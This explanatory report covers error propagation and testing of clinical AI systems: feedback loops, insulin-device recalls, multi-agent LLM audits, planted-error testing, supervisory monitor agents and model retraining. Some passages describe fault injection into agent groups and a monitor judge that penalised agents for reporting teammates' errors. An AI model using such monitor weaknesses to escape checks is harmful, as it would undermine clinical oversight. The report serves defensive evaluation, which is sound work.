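In a straight chain, an error passes through each tool once. *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (posted April 2026) simulated what could happen when part of the output returns to an earlier tool. It covered five kinds of administrative AI in primary care: scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referral management. The simulation ran 100 times, using 1,000 fictional patients generated by the program Synthea. Published research supplied some of the settings, including a 28% error rate in triage and a shift of 8 percentage points towards higher-level billing codes for visits.

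The study's main measure, the Cascade Amplification Factor, is the ratio of the error that accumulates when the tools run together to the sum of their individual errors. At 1.0 the errors add up. Below 1.0 they partly cancel, and above 1.0 the combined error is larger than the sum.

| Tools in the simulation | Factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| All five, without a loop | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
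| All five, with referrals feeding back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

Errors can cancel when, for example, one tool leaves out details and the next chooses codes that are too high. Adding three more tools brought the factor close to 1.0. Adding the loop, the only difference between the last two rows, raised the factor well past 1.2, the study's preset threshold for clinical relevance. About 61% of the simulated harm in the full pipeline was related to care, mainly from patients not receiving interventions they needed.

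The intervals are narrow, but they measure variation between runs of the same simulation and are not evidence that any real clinic has a loop like this one.

The total error could depend heavily on the strength of the loop, as a simple calculation separate from the study's own model shows. If a fraction *g* of each error returns to the start and causes further error in proportion, the total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + … times the original error, which approaches 1 ÷ (1 − *g*) as long as *g* is below 1. The loop in the simulation multiplied the original error by about 2.2, which would require 55% of each error to return. If 17% returned, the total would be about 1.2 times the original, and if 80% returned, it would be five times. At 100% or more, it would keep growing. A receptionist who caught half of the returning errors would reduce the returning share from 55% to about 28%, and the multiplier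 from 2.2 to 1.4.

The number of cycles matters too. In *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a follow-up that deliberately disturbed the same simulated pipeline, the only scenario to pass the 1.2 threshold ran for 100 feedback cycles. *Artificial Epidemiology* (2026) reports a far stronger effect in another simulation, where a loop amplified distortions in diagnosis codes 17 to 21 times in five cycles, or about 1.8 times per cycle. The two studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that the modeller's assumptions largely determine the size of the effect.

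A loop can almost certainly amplify errors, but how much it does so in a particular clinic is an open question. Staff could begin to answer it by following a sample of wrong referrals and counting how many lead to another wrong booking.

In the simple calculation above, removing the loop cuts the total error by 55%, and halving every tool's error rate cuts it by 50%. A hospital would have good reason to do either, so the April study's closing advice, "Govern the loop, not the tool," probably goes too far.

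### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* explains the jump from 1.009 to 2.245 using a theory from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow set out the theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant.

The theory sorts systems by how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. In a system with linear interactions, steps follow a sequence that operators expect and can see. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators did not foresee or cannot follow at the time. Tight coupling, for Perrow, means that there is little slack between parts, so one event quickly causes the next and nobody has time to step in or find a substitute.

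Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident, in which several small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

According to the April study, the feedback loop changes the administrative tools from a linear system into a complex one. This is partly right, since a loop makes it harder to tell which tool caused an error. But the loop was part of the simulation's design, so the simulation doesn't show an unexpected interaction and only illustrates Perrow's idea without testing it. Administrative work in primary care also tends to have plenty of slack. A wrong referral may sit for days before the appointment, and the patient can call to question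 it.

The theory is disputed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but had good safety records. They credited those records to training and constant checking. An assurer can still use Perrow's two properties to decide which links to examine first. A link that staff can't see and that acts within seconds deserves attention before one that a clerk reviews the next morning. Slack can also be added, for example by making the queue software wait for a second oxygen reading before it moves anyone.

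### Glucose sensors and automated insulin dosing

Automated insulin dosing leaves much less room for error. People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin can make it dangerously low. In an automated system, a sensor worn on the body estimates glucose, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. The insulin then changes the next reading. This feedback loop is deliberate and normally keeps glucose steady. But if the sensor reads falsely low, the controller reduces insulin, the true level rises, and the sensor may keep reading low.

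In November 2025 Abbott Diabetes Care wrote to customers about certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that gave falsely low readings. Abbott called the action a correction, and the FDA later classified it as its most serious type of recall. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem by 7 January 2026. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott glucose sensors recalled after faulty readings linked to deaths* reported that about 3 million sensors were affected. At an earlier count, about 60 of the more than 700 injuries worldwide, and none of the deaths, had occurred in the United States.

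It is unclear whether automated dosing contributed to any of these injuries, and the FDA's notice gives no count of injuries involving it. The notice describes harm through people's own decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping insulin because a reading was low. But it also includes instructions for people who use the sensor with a connected insulin device, so some faulty sensors may have sent readings to one. In that case, the controller could have withheld insulin without the patient making any decision. The recall is strong evidence that a wrong reading can lead to serious harm, but only indirect evidence about what happens when software acts on it.

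A fault at the other end of the system can have a similar result. In November 2026 Tandem Diabetes recalled certain Mobi insulin pumps that could falsely detect a blockage and stop insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem by 28 October. The sensor and the dosing calculation could both have been right in these cases, because the fault was in a safety check.

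Many dosing algorithms are not learned models, so neither recall should count as a failure of clinical AI. The FDA's *Product Classification* includes controllers that pause and resume insulin at specified glucose thresholds, and an engineer can write that behavior as fixed rules. The case is still useful because the links between devices are automatic and the FDA has written rules for those links.

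The rules divide the system into sensors, controllers and pumps that can come from different companies. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for sensors. For example, when an adult's sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70% of readings must be within 15% of a laboratory blood test and more than 99% within 40%. The maker must show this with statistical confidence in a clinical study. In the same study, no sensor may read below 70 when the true level is above 180. The rule also prohibits gaps in the data that would prevent a connected device from working as intended.

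These limits still allow some large errors. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and almost three of them could be off by more than 40%. A controller that reacted fully to each reading would be unsafe even with a sensor that met the standard.

The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers the software between the sensor and the pump, and much of it deals with the failures in the hospital's table. A controller must keep therapy safe when it loses contact with a sensor or pump, or receives data outside the specified limits. It must log its commands, the confirmations it receives, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Its maker and the makers of connected devices must agree on who will handle complaints, report injuries and investigate them. The controller may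 take readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor rule and send commands only to pumps cleared under a matching pump rule, unless the FDA accepts another type. The pump and controller must also share information such as battery level, remaining insulin and errors.

The Omnipod 5 insulin controller, for example, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to a device summary published by Innolitics. In this mode, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed background rate of insulin. It returns to full automatic dosing when it receives a valid reading.

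A wrong value is harder to handle than a missing one. If a sensor reports 65 mg/dL when the true level is 200, the number is within the expected range, so the controller is unlikely to reject it. The sensor rule is meant to prevent such errors at the source through clinical studies and manufacturing controls. But the Abbott recall involved specific lots, which suggests that good study results may offer little protection against a bad batch made later.

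Nothing comparable governs the link between the pneumonia patient's deterioration score and the scan queue. Her hospital could still borrow several of the requirements by naming the programs allowed to read the score, logging each value they receive, deciding what the queue should do when the score is out of date, and agreeing in advance which company investigates when a scan goes wrong. Links between agents built on language models would need more than this, because the agents' messages have no fixed range to check.

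### One vendor's model at many hospitals

An error can also reach many hospitals at once, without passing between them, if they all bought the same model. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) uses the Epic Sepsis Model as an example. Each hospital that adopted the model also took on its validation assumptions, cut-off logic and performance limits. The weaknesses researchers found at Michigan could therefore have affected hundreds of other hospitals.

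Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 separate models, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average, five hospitals will have a faulty model, and the chance that all 100 will is almost zero. If they instead share one model with the same 5% chance, there is a 95% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average is still five, but if the shared model is faulty, all 100 hospitals need help at the same time, and none can show the others what normal performance looks like.

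A single hospital may have trouble detecting the fault. *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* also describes a study by Zech and colleagues of a model that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It was trained on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the NIH Clinical Center, where 1% did. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.82 at a third. Ranking the X-rays from the first two systems only by each hospital's pneumonia rate gave 0.86. Similar models identified the hospital with more than 99.9% accuracy, so much of this model's apparent skill could have come from recognising where an X-ray was taken. Testing only at the original hospitals would not have revealed this.

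Comparing sites is a practical way to find shared faults. When sepsis alerts surged early in the pandemic, nurses at one hospital could see only that their own workload had risen, while counts from 24 hospitals showed that the surge was much wider. A hospital could ask its vendor whether other customers have reported the same change, and exchange basic figures, such as alerts per patient, with other users. For these comparisons, the map needs to include the exact version of each model and the cut-off in use.

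Sharing a model has advantages too. A hundred hospitals can pool the cost of testing one model properly, and the vendor can correct a fault for all of them with a single release. But a release can also introduce a new fault at every hospital on the same day. Hospitals can reduce that risk by having a few sites run the new version first, and by keeping a fallback that doesn't depend on the same vendor. A second product is a poor fallback if it uses the same foundation model, so the assurer has to ask which model each product is built on.

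## Testing groups of AI agents that pass work to one another

Two products can share a foundation model without the hospital knowing, but developers of medical multi-agent systems often build several agents on the same model deliberately. The agents examine one patient's case, comment on each other's opinions and combine them into a single answer. This imitates a hospital team meeting, and the developers hope that one agent will catch another's mistake. A hospital considering such a system needs to test whether that happens.

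### How a group of agents reaches an answer

Suppose the pneumonia patient's hospital asks a group of agents each morning whether she needs intensive care. A coordinating agent first assigns roles, such as respiratory specialist, cardiologist and radiologist. A role is a written instruction, so if all the agents run on the same model, the "radiologist" has no training that the "cardiologist" lacks. Each agent reads her record and writes an opinion. The agents then read one another's opinions and can revise their own. Finally, another agent combines the opinions into a synthesis, which becomes the group's answer unless the agents still disagree and the system starts another round.

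The agents, like tools that share a data feed, all read the same false oxygen level of 82%, so their agreement that the patient is in respiratory failure would not confirm the reading. Three doctors could make the same mistake, but any of them might notice at the bedside that the sensor clip was loose.

Discussion between agents can make a shared mistake look more certain. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which agents repeatedly read the same unsupported claim in each other's messages and treat the agreement as evidence that it is correct.

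### The MedAgentAudit study

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six published systems step by step. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six public datasets. Three datasets contain text (licensing exam questions, harder specialist questions and questions about research abstracts), and three contain pathology or radiology images. Each system answered every question with each of four models, which makes 6 × 6 × 4 × 100 = 14,400 cases. All were benchmark questions with known answers, and none affected a patient's care.

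The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3 for text, and GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash, GLM-4.6V and Qwen-3VL for images. All date from 2025, and the two Qwen models were small versions. Every agent in a group ran on the same model.

To decide what to look for, the researchers collected 3,600 logs of the systems working on other questions. GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten kinds of failure. Experts then read another 360 logs and found no other kinds.

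An automated auditor running on Gemini-3-Flash looked for these failures at set points in each of the 14,400 cases, without affecting the answers. The table gives the share of audited cases in which each failure occurred at least once.

| Stage | Failure | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | An agent reports something that the text or image doesn't support | 16.63% |
| First reading | An agent ignores or misuses the input, such as the image | 4.59% |
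| Roles | The system picks the wrong specialists | 22.71% |
| Roles | A "specialist" gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| Discussion | An agent repeats its initial view without adding anything | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Contradictory claims remain unresolved | 9.33% |
| Synthesis | The answer relies on an agent's role instead of the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Synthesis | The answer changes between rounds without new information | 18.53% |
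| Synthesis | Agents give incompatible reasons for one answer, and nobody resolves them | 5.48% |
| Synthesis | The majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |

To validate the auditor, the researchers had three medical experts judge 200 steps that it had flagged and 200 that it had not. By majority vote, the experts rejected 48 of the flags and found six failures that the auditor had missed. Zhu and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 96.5%, but using equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps inflates this figure for rare failures. Suppose the auditor flags 50 of 1,000 steps. At the same error rates, 38 of the flags would be right, but the auditor would miss about 29 failures among the other 950 steps, so its sensitivity would be about 57%. The percentages in the table can separate common failures from rare ones, but they aren't accurate enough to rank the rare ones.

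The 98.42% figure sounds worse than it is, because it would include an agent that was right from the start and repeated itself. The result suggests that discussion rarely adds new evidence, but many of those cases still ended with the right answer. The 5.11% figure may sound too reassuring. A majority can override a correct minority only when the agents disagree and most of them are wrong, so the rate among such cases must be higher.

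Authority bias appeared in 35.30% of first-round syntheses, 63.23% of second-round ones and 68.75% of third-round ones. But the auditor checked 4,802 first-round syntheses, only 310 second-round ones and 96 third-round ones. The cases that went past the first round were probably harder, so the rise doesn't show that another round makes the bias worse in any given case. On text questions, authority bias affected about 3% of cases with GPT-5.2 and 34% with the small Qwen-3. On images, the rate with GPT-5.2 was about 23%.

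### A correct answer that became wrong

One question in the study asked whether a pathology image showed the petrous part of the temporal bone, the dense bone around the inner ear. The system was MAC, running on Qwen-3VL. In MAC, agents without specialist roles debate until a supervising agent finds that they agree.

In the first round, one agent chose the correct answer but described a white specimen label in the image as a "surgical clamp". This implied that the image showed a patient during an operation rather than a post-mortem specimen. In the later discussion, the agents built on this description instead of correcting it, and they eventually agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

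Checking only the agent's first answer would have missed the problem, because that answer was right. A clinician who saw only the final answer would have seen a unanimous recommendation, with no sign that it was based on a misread label.

### Groups compared with a single model

The researchers also gave the same questions to each model on its own. Pooling their published results gives the following accuracy.

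| System | How it reaches an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | One model answers directly | 73.7% |
| MAC | General experts debate until a supervisor finds agreement | 74.3% |
| ColaCare | Agents with fixed roles review a draft conclusion | 74.3% |
| MDAgents | One agent answers easy questions and teams answer harder ones | 74.0% |
| ReConcile | Agents read each other's answers, then vote | 73.6% |
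| MedAgents | Specialists chosen for the case review a synthesis | 73.3% |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety supervisors review a preliminary analysis | 70.2% |

Across the 144 combinations of system, dataset and model, the group beat the single model 57 times, tied 17 times and did worse 70 times. Many of these differences were only a few questions in 100 and could be due to chance. Still, the groups used many more model calls than the single model, with little benefit.

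Systems with fewer failures in their discussions did not always give better answers. HealthcareAgent showed authority bias in 10.6% of its cases but had the lowest accuracy, while MedAgents showed it in 49.4% and came close to the single model's accuracy. Exam questions may understate HealthcareAgent's value, since its supervisors look for emergencies and ethical problems as well as medical errors.

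### Planting errors on purpose

MedAgentAudit recorded errors that arose naturally. In fault injection, researchers deliberately introduce an error and track its effects. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) recommends fault injection for communication faults that are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

An error does much more harm when it enters through input that all the agents share. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted factual errors in six kinds of agent group that were answering general knowledge questions. An error in the shared input cut average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to a single agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was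 in the shared input. The slipped finger clip is an error in shared input, and adding more agents that read the same record is unlikely to help.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread. They ran each question with and without the error and measured how strongly a change in each agent's input affected its output. Their method multiplies these effects along a path and adds them where paths meet. For example, if one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 30% reaches the end. If a second path carries another 10%, the total is 40%.

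The method ranked test conditions from least to most affected, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ranking, where 1.0 would be a perfect match. The best simpler method reached 0.36 to 0.58. A hospital could use such estimates to decide which agents to examine first, although a good ranking doesn't mean the predicted sizes of the effects are accurate.

In *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added wrong or correct hints to simulated medical consultations. A doctor agent questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. The researchers inserted the hints when the doctor agent's working diagnosis was changing sharply. Across 50 cases, the doctor agent diagnosed correctly 50% of the time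 without a hint, 48% with a wrong hint and 60% with a correct hint that included reasons.

The effect was larger in a subset of 25 cases. Accuracy fell from 60% to 32% when the wrong hint came during the conversation with the patient, and to 40% when it came during the specialist consultation. This suggests that early misinformation does more damage, but the gap between 32% and 40% is only two cases. Wrong hints also led the doctor agent to request more tests and disagree more often with the specialist, so a sudden rise in either could be a warning sign.

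An error may go unnoticed until long after it occurs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of general-purpose agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. In one collection of runs, the median was 8.5 steps for misread observations and five for invented facts, though these figures are based on only 10 and 25 cases, respectively. A reviewer who checked only the last few messages before a bad answer would often miss the cause.

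### Whether agents can correct one another

Developers of agent groups reply that review by other agents can remove errors. In *MedGuards* (2026), a proposed system for finding and correcting mistakes in medical text, agents compare and debate their answers so that the result depends less on any one of them.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers on general topics along chains of agents. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the revisions seem to have removed or altered some correct statements too, which in a medical note could include a patient's allergy.

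*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) concludes that discussion between models can improve diagnosis and safety in eye care, especially when the individual models are weaker than the best available. The MedAgentAudit results fit this pattern, with groups beating the single model in 21 of 36 comparisons using the small Qwen models but only 10 of 36 using GPT-5.2. A hospital that already uses a strong model probably has less to gain from a group. It is also unclear which arrangement of agents works best, a question that *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) calls "underexplored".

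A checker that can block an action may be more useful than one that only comments. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) compared agents limited only by their permissions with agents whose actions also had to pass fixed rules and a language-model checker. The extra checks cut high-severity errors by 5.0 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which agent model the researchers left out of the calculation. When the researchers repeated part of the test with a larger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, high-severity errors did not fall, and the new checker blocked about half as many actions. The repeat used only 48 scenarios, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to assume that a larger model is a better checker.

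Review probably works best when the reviewer can compare a claim with something the first agent didn't write, such as the original scan, a fixed rule or a second oxygen reading. In the temporal bone case, the image was available throughout, but the agents never returned to the label in their discussion.

### Agents that change without retraining

Generative products can change while their models stay locked, and an agent can make some of these changes itself. It may store notes from earlier cases and read them later, rewrite its own instructions after a mistake, or gain a new tool, such as a program that checks for drug interactions.

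Such changes can improve the agent, but they can also spread errors. Suppose the agent that drafts the pneumonia patient's notes receives several false oxygen readings and stores the lesson that low oxygen on her ward usually means respiratory failure. The next day it reads that lesson and writes a diagnosis of respiratory failure in another patient's note. This feedback loop takes one night, while the one through the deterioration score takes until the spring retraining.

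The model's version number is therefore no longer enough to identify what the hospital tested. The hospital needs to record the model, instructions, memory, tools and permissions together as one version, and be able to restore them all. If it restores only the old model, the false lesson stays in the memory. Agents that start out identical on two wards may also differ a month later, so a test on one ward may not apply to the other. A cautious hospital could freeze the memory and instructions during use, and release changes in batches after testing them.

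There is little research on this problem. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 105 mainly concerned behaviour, while only 14 mainly concerned whether a system remains valid over time. The testing tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can plant faults in messages between agents, calls to a model and calls to other software, but not yet in memory.

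*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, July 2026) surveys more than 300 studies, mainly on medical imaging, and describes clinical self-evolution as "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability". It also found that no system had fully reached the highest level on the survey's autonomy scale, at which an agent runs a whole clinical workflow and calls a human only for exceptions.

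The survey covers work up to June 2026. In September, the FDA's list included no generative AI device, so an authorised self-improving agent of this kind was still unlikely to exist. Hospitals could, however, be running unlisted agents of their own.

### Supervisory agents and the ADVOCATE programme

One proposed safeguard is a supervisory agent that would monitor clinical agents after deployment to check that they remain safe and effective. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, is paying for one through its ADVOCATE programme. The programme also aims to produce a clinical agent for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. That agent would help to schedule appointments, write and modify prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in.

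The programme's manager, Warraich, expects the supervisory agent to be the harder of the two to build, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. That agent is meant to work for any disease and to provide the ongoing monitoring that continuously learning systems lack. ARPA-H plans to involve the FDA throughout.

Evidence from patients is some way off. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* describes two years of building and independently testing prototypes, followed by 15 months of large studies that compare the agents with usual care. ARPA-H planned to choose its teams in June 2026, so those studies would start around mid-2028.

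A supervisory agent can fail in the same ways as the agents it supervises, particularly if it shares their model or reads only what they wrote. It can also misjudge good behaviour. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that penalised agents for reporting other agents' mistakes. A supervisor with this flaw might mark down an agent for warning that the pneumonia patient's reading of 82% looked wrong, because the warning repeats the false number. Hospitals should therefore test the supervisor with planted errors too, including some that another agent has already reported.

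### A test procedure

Testing each agent separately is not enough, because failures often arise from how agents, tools and memory work together, as Mirto and colleagues point out. Scoring only the final answer can also mislead. *MEDOPENCLAW and MEDFLOW-BENCH* (2026) tested agents that had to search complete scans using medical imaging software. On lung scans, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 out of 1 for its answers, but 0.03 when an answer counted only if the agent also identified the correct evidence. On brain scans, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 either way.

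A hospital could test a whole group as follows.

1. Collect past cases with confirmed answers, and remove anything staff recorded after the decision.
2. Run the group on each case several times without planted errors, to learn how often its answer changes by itself.
3. Run a single model on the same cases with the same records and tools. Since a group makes many model calls, also let the single model answer several times and take its most common answer.
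4. Plant one error at a time, at every step, and run both systems again wherever the error applies to both.
5. Log every message, tool result and memory entry. Find the first agent that accepted the error, any agent that questioned it, and whether it reached the final answer.
6. Ask clinicians to grade the harm each wrong answer could cause. If an automated auditor reads the logs, have them check some of the steps it did not flag as well as some that it did.

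For the pneumonia patient, the planted errors might look like this.

| Step | Planted error | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared record | Oxygen of 82% instead of 94% | An agent asks for a second reading |
| Roles | A dermatologist replaces the respiratory specialist | The coordinator corrects the role |
| First reading | One agent reports a clot that isn't on the scan | Another agent checks the scan and objects |
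| Discussion | "No sign of sepsis" becomes "sign of sepsis" | An agent returns to the record |
| Tool | The laboratory system returns another patient's result | An agent notices the wrong identity |
| Memory | A false lesson from an earlier case | The patient's own record takes priority |
| Synthesis | The draft leaves out a dissenting opinion | The final answer shows the disagreement |

Suppose the group is right in 82 of 100 cases without planted errors and the single model in 80, but a false oxygen reading cuts these figures to 60 for the group and 68 for the single model. The single model is then probably the better choice, because the group loses its small advantage in the situation where the hospital wanted a second opinion.

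Even if none of 100 planted errors reaches the final answer, the true rate of errors getting through could still be as high as about 3%. The result also applies only to the version the hospital tested, so the hospital needs to repeat the test whenever it introduces a new model, instruction, tool or batch of memories.

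## Deciding whether a model may change after release

Retesting every new version takes time, so a hospital has good reason to leave a working model alone. But a model fitted to old records can gradually stop matching the hospital's patients, treatments and equipment as these change. The hospital has to weigh the harm an update might do against the harm of not updating.

### Why accuracy drifts

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so more patients are of a kind that was rare in the training data. The deterioration score's inputs would shift this way if the pneumonia patient's hospital opened a ward for very old people. Concept drift is a change in the link between the inputs and the outcome. For example, if a new treatment kept more pneumonia patients out of intensive care, the same pulse and oxygen level would mean a lower risk than before.

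*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives three sources of such changes. New record software may store the same information in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and change the mix of illnesses its hospital treats. A celebrity's diagnosis may prompt many people to seek tests for a rare condition. A model that comes from another hospital can also be mismatched from the first day, a problem that *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) calls setting drift.

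Staff can sometimes correct the input and leave the model as it is, as the Toronto developers did when they rescaled the new troponin results. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team watch for planned changes, such as a revised coding standard, and convert the affected inputs in advance. This advance work doesn't help with changes that nobody announces.

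### Locking a model or recalibrating it

Locking a model protects patients from a bad update, but the model can become less accurate, depending on how fast conditions change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008–2010.

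Some models hold up better without updates. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* (2025) tested models that predict resistance to seven antibiotics. On patients from 2023, the original models did about as well as versions that were fully retrained or updated with the latest year's data. Resistance rates had been fairly stable, and the comparison covered only one year. Locking a model suits cases like this, as long as someone keeps checking its performance.

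Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks without refitting the model. The usual method works on the odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

Changing only *a*, the intercept, raises or lowers every risk. Changing *b*, the slope, spreads the risks out or draws them together. If *b* stays at 1 and *a* is 0.69, everyone's odds double, so a risk of 10% becomes 18% and a risk of 50% becomes 67%, but the AUROC stays the same.

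Recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it needs far fewer recent patients than retraining does. It suits a model that still ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high or too low. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* (2026) recommends trying it first and moving to partial or full retraining if necessary. Like any new version, a recalibrated score can affect connected software. For example, the patient whose predicted risk rose from 10% to 18% would now exceed a scan queue's 15% cut-off.

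Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested recalibration using 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 records to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then ran them on records from 2014 to 2023. A drift detector prompted an update when calibration worsened. They recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

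The updates stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy (the share of patients they classified correctly). The updates restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model, but its sensitivity fell below its starting level. Readmissions had become less common, so recalibration probably moved some patients who were later readmitted below the unchanged cut-off.

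Updating the models did not benefit all patient groups equally. The pneumonia model's accuracy had fallen faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration improved it for both without closing the gap. Updating shrank the difference in accuracy between women and men almost to its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for mortality, but had no effect on it for pneumonia. Women had only 9% of the operations, so a detector tracking overall calibration responded mainly to results for men. A hospital should therefore check an update's results for each group as well as overall.

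### Retraining on a schedule

Retraining can repair a model's ranking as well as its calibration. Two studies from Perth, Australia, tested how often retraining is worth doing. Their models used the first nursing assessment to predict whether an emergency patient would need admission.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 visits to a general hospital in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, either leaving it fixed or retraining it on all the data so far.

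| Average, 2018–2023 | Fixed | Half-yearly retraining | Quarterly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Gap between predicted and observed risk (percentage points) | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Error in predicted daily admissions | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Retraining helped, but doing it twice as often brought no further measurable benefit. Over the six years, the quarterly schedule would have produced 23 new versions and the half-yearly one 11, so a hospital would have had 12 more versions to test. The lack of further benefit may be because each retraining added new visits to all the old ones, so that by the last quarterly retraining, the newest quarter made up only about 3% of the data. A model trained only on recent visits might adapt faster to change, but it would have fewer cases to learn from.

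The fixed model's AUROC was 0.860 on the 2016–2017 data and higher in 2018–2023, but the gap between predicted and observed risk also grew, from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. A hospital that tracked only AUROC could have concluded that the model was improving.

The same group's study of children, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), covered 409,307 visits between July 2018 and June 2024. It compared nine retraining intervals, from a week to three years, with a model that never changed. One of its measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for admission, 0 for discharge). Lower scores are better. If a model gives a child an 80% risk of admission, the squared difference is 0.04 if the child is admitted and 0.64 if the child is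 sent home.

The Brier score was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without retraining. About 20% of the children were admitted, so predicting a 20% risk for every child would have scored about 0.16. The unchanged model was therefore still useful on average, but it got worse over time. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its error in predicted daily admissions rose from 2.7 to 10.6 at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day.

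Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly retraining, with average errors of 2.7 and 2.6 admissions a day. Quarterly retraining again did no better than half-yearly retraining, with average errors of 3.7 and 3.5. The timing of each retraining probably mattered as well as the interval, because much of the drift began in early 2022, during Western Australia's largest COVID-19 wave.

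Each retraining took only about five minutes on four powerful graphics processors. The larger burden is testing 52 versions a year instead of 12. Each version needs testing because, as Hatherley points out, the latest isn't necessarily the most correct, and adding data can reduce a model's accuracy. Scheduled retraining suits a model that faces steady change and has enough recent patients with reliable outcomes.

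Both Perth studies replayed records from years when neither model was in use. The predictions therefore couldn't have influenced staff or changed who was admitted, so each retraining used outcomes the model hadn't affected. The surgical study was also a replay. All three studies support updating under favourable conditions, but none shows that it would work as well in a live system, where retraining on outcomes the model had affected could reduce or reverse the benefit.

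### Retraining on a trigger or continuously

A hospital can instead retrain the model when a trigger is met, such as the error rate rising by a set amount. In theory, this protects against sudden changes between scheduled updates and avoids unnecessary new versions when little has changed. However, it is difficult to tell a real change from chance variation.

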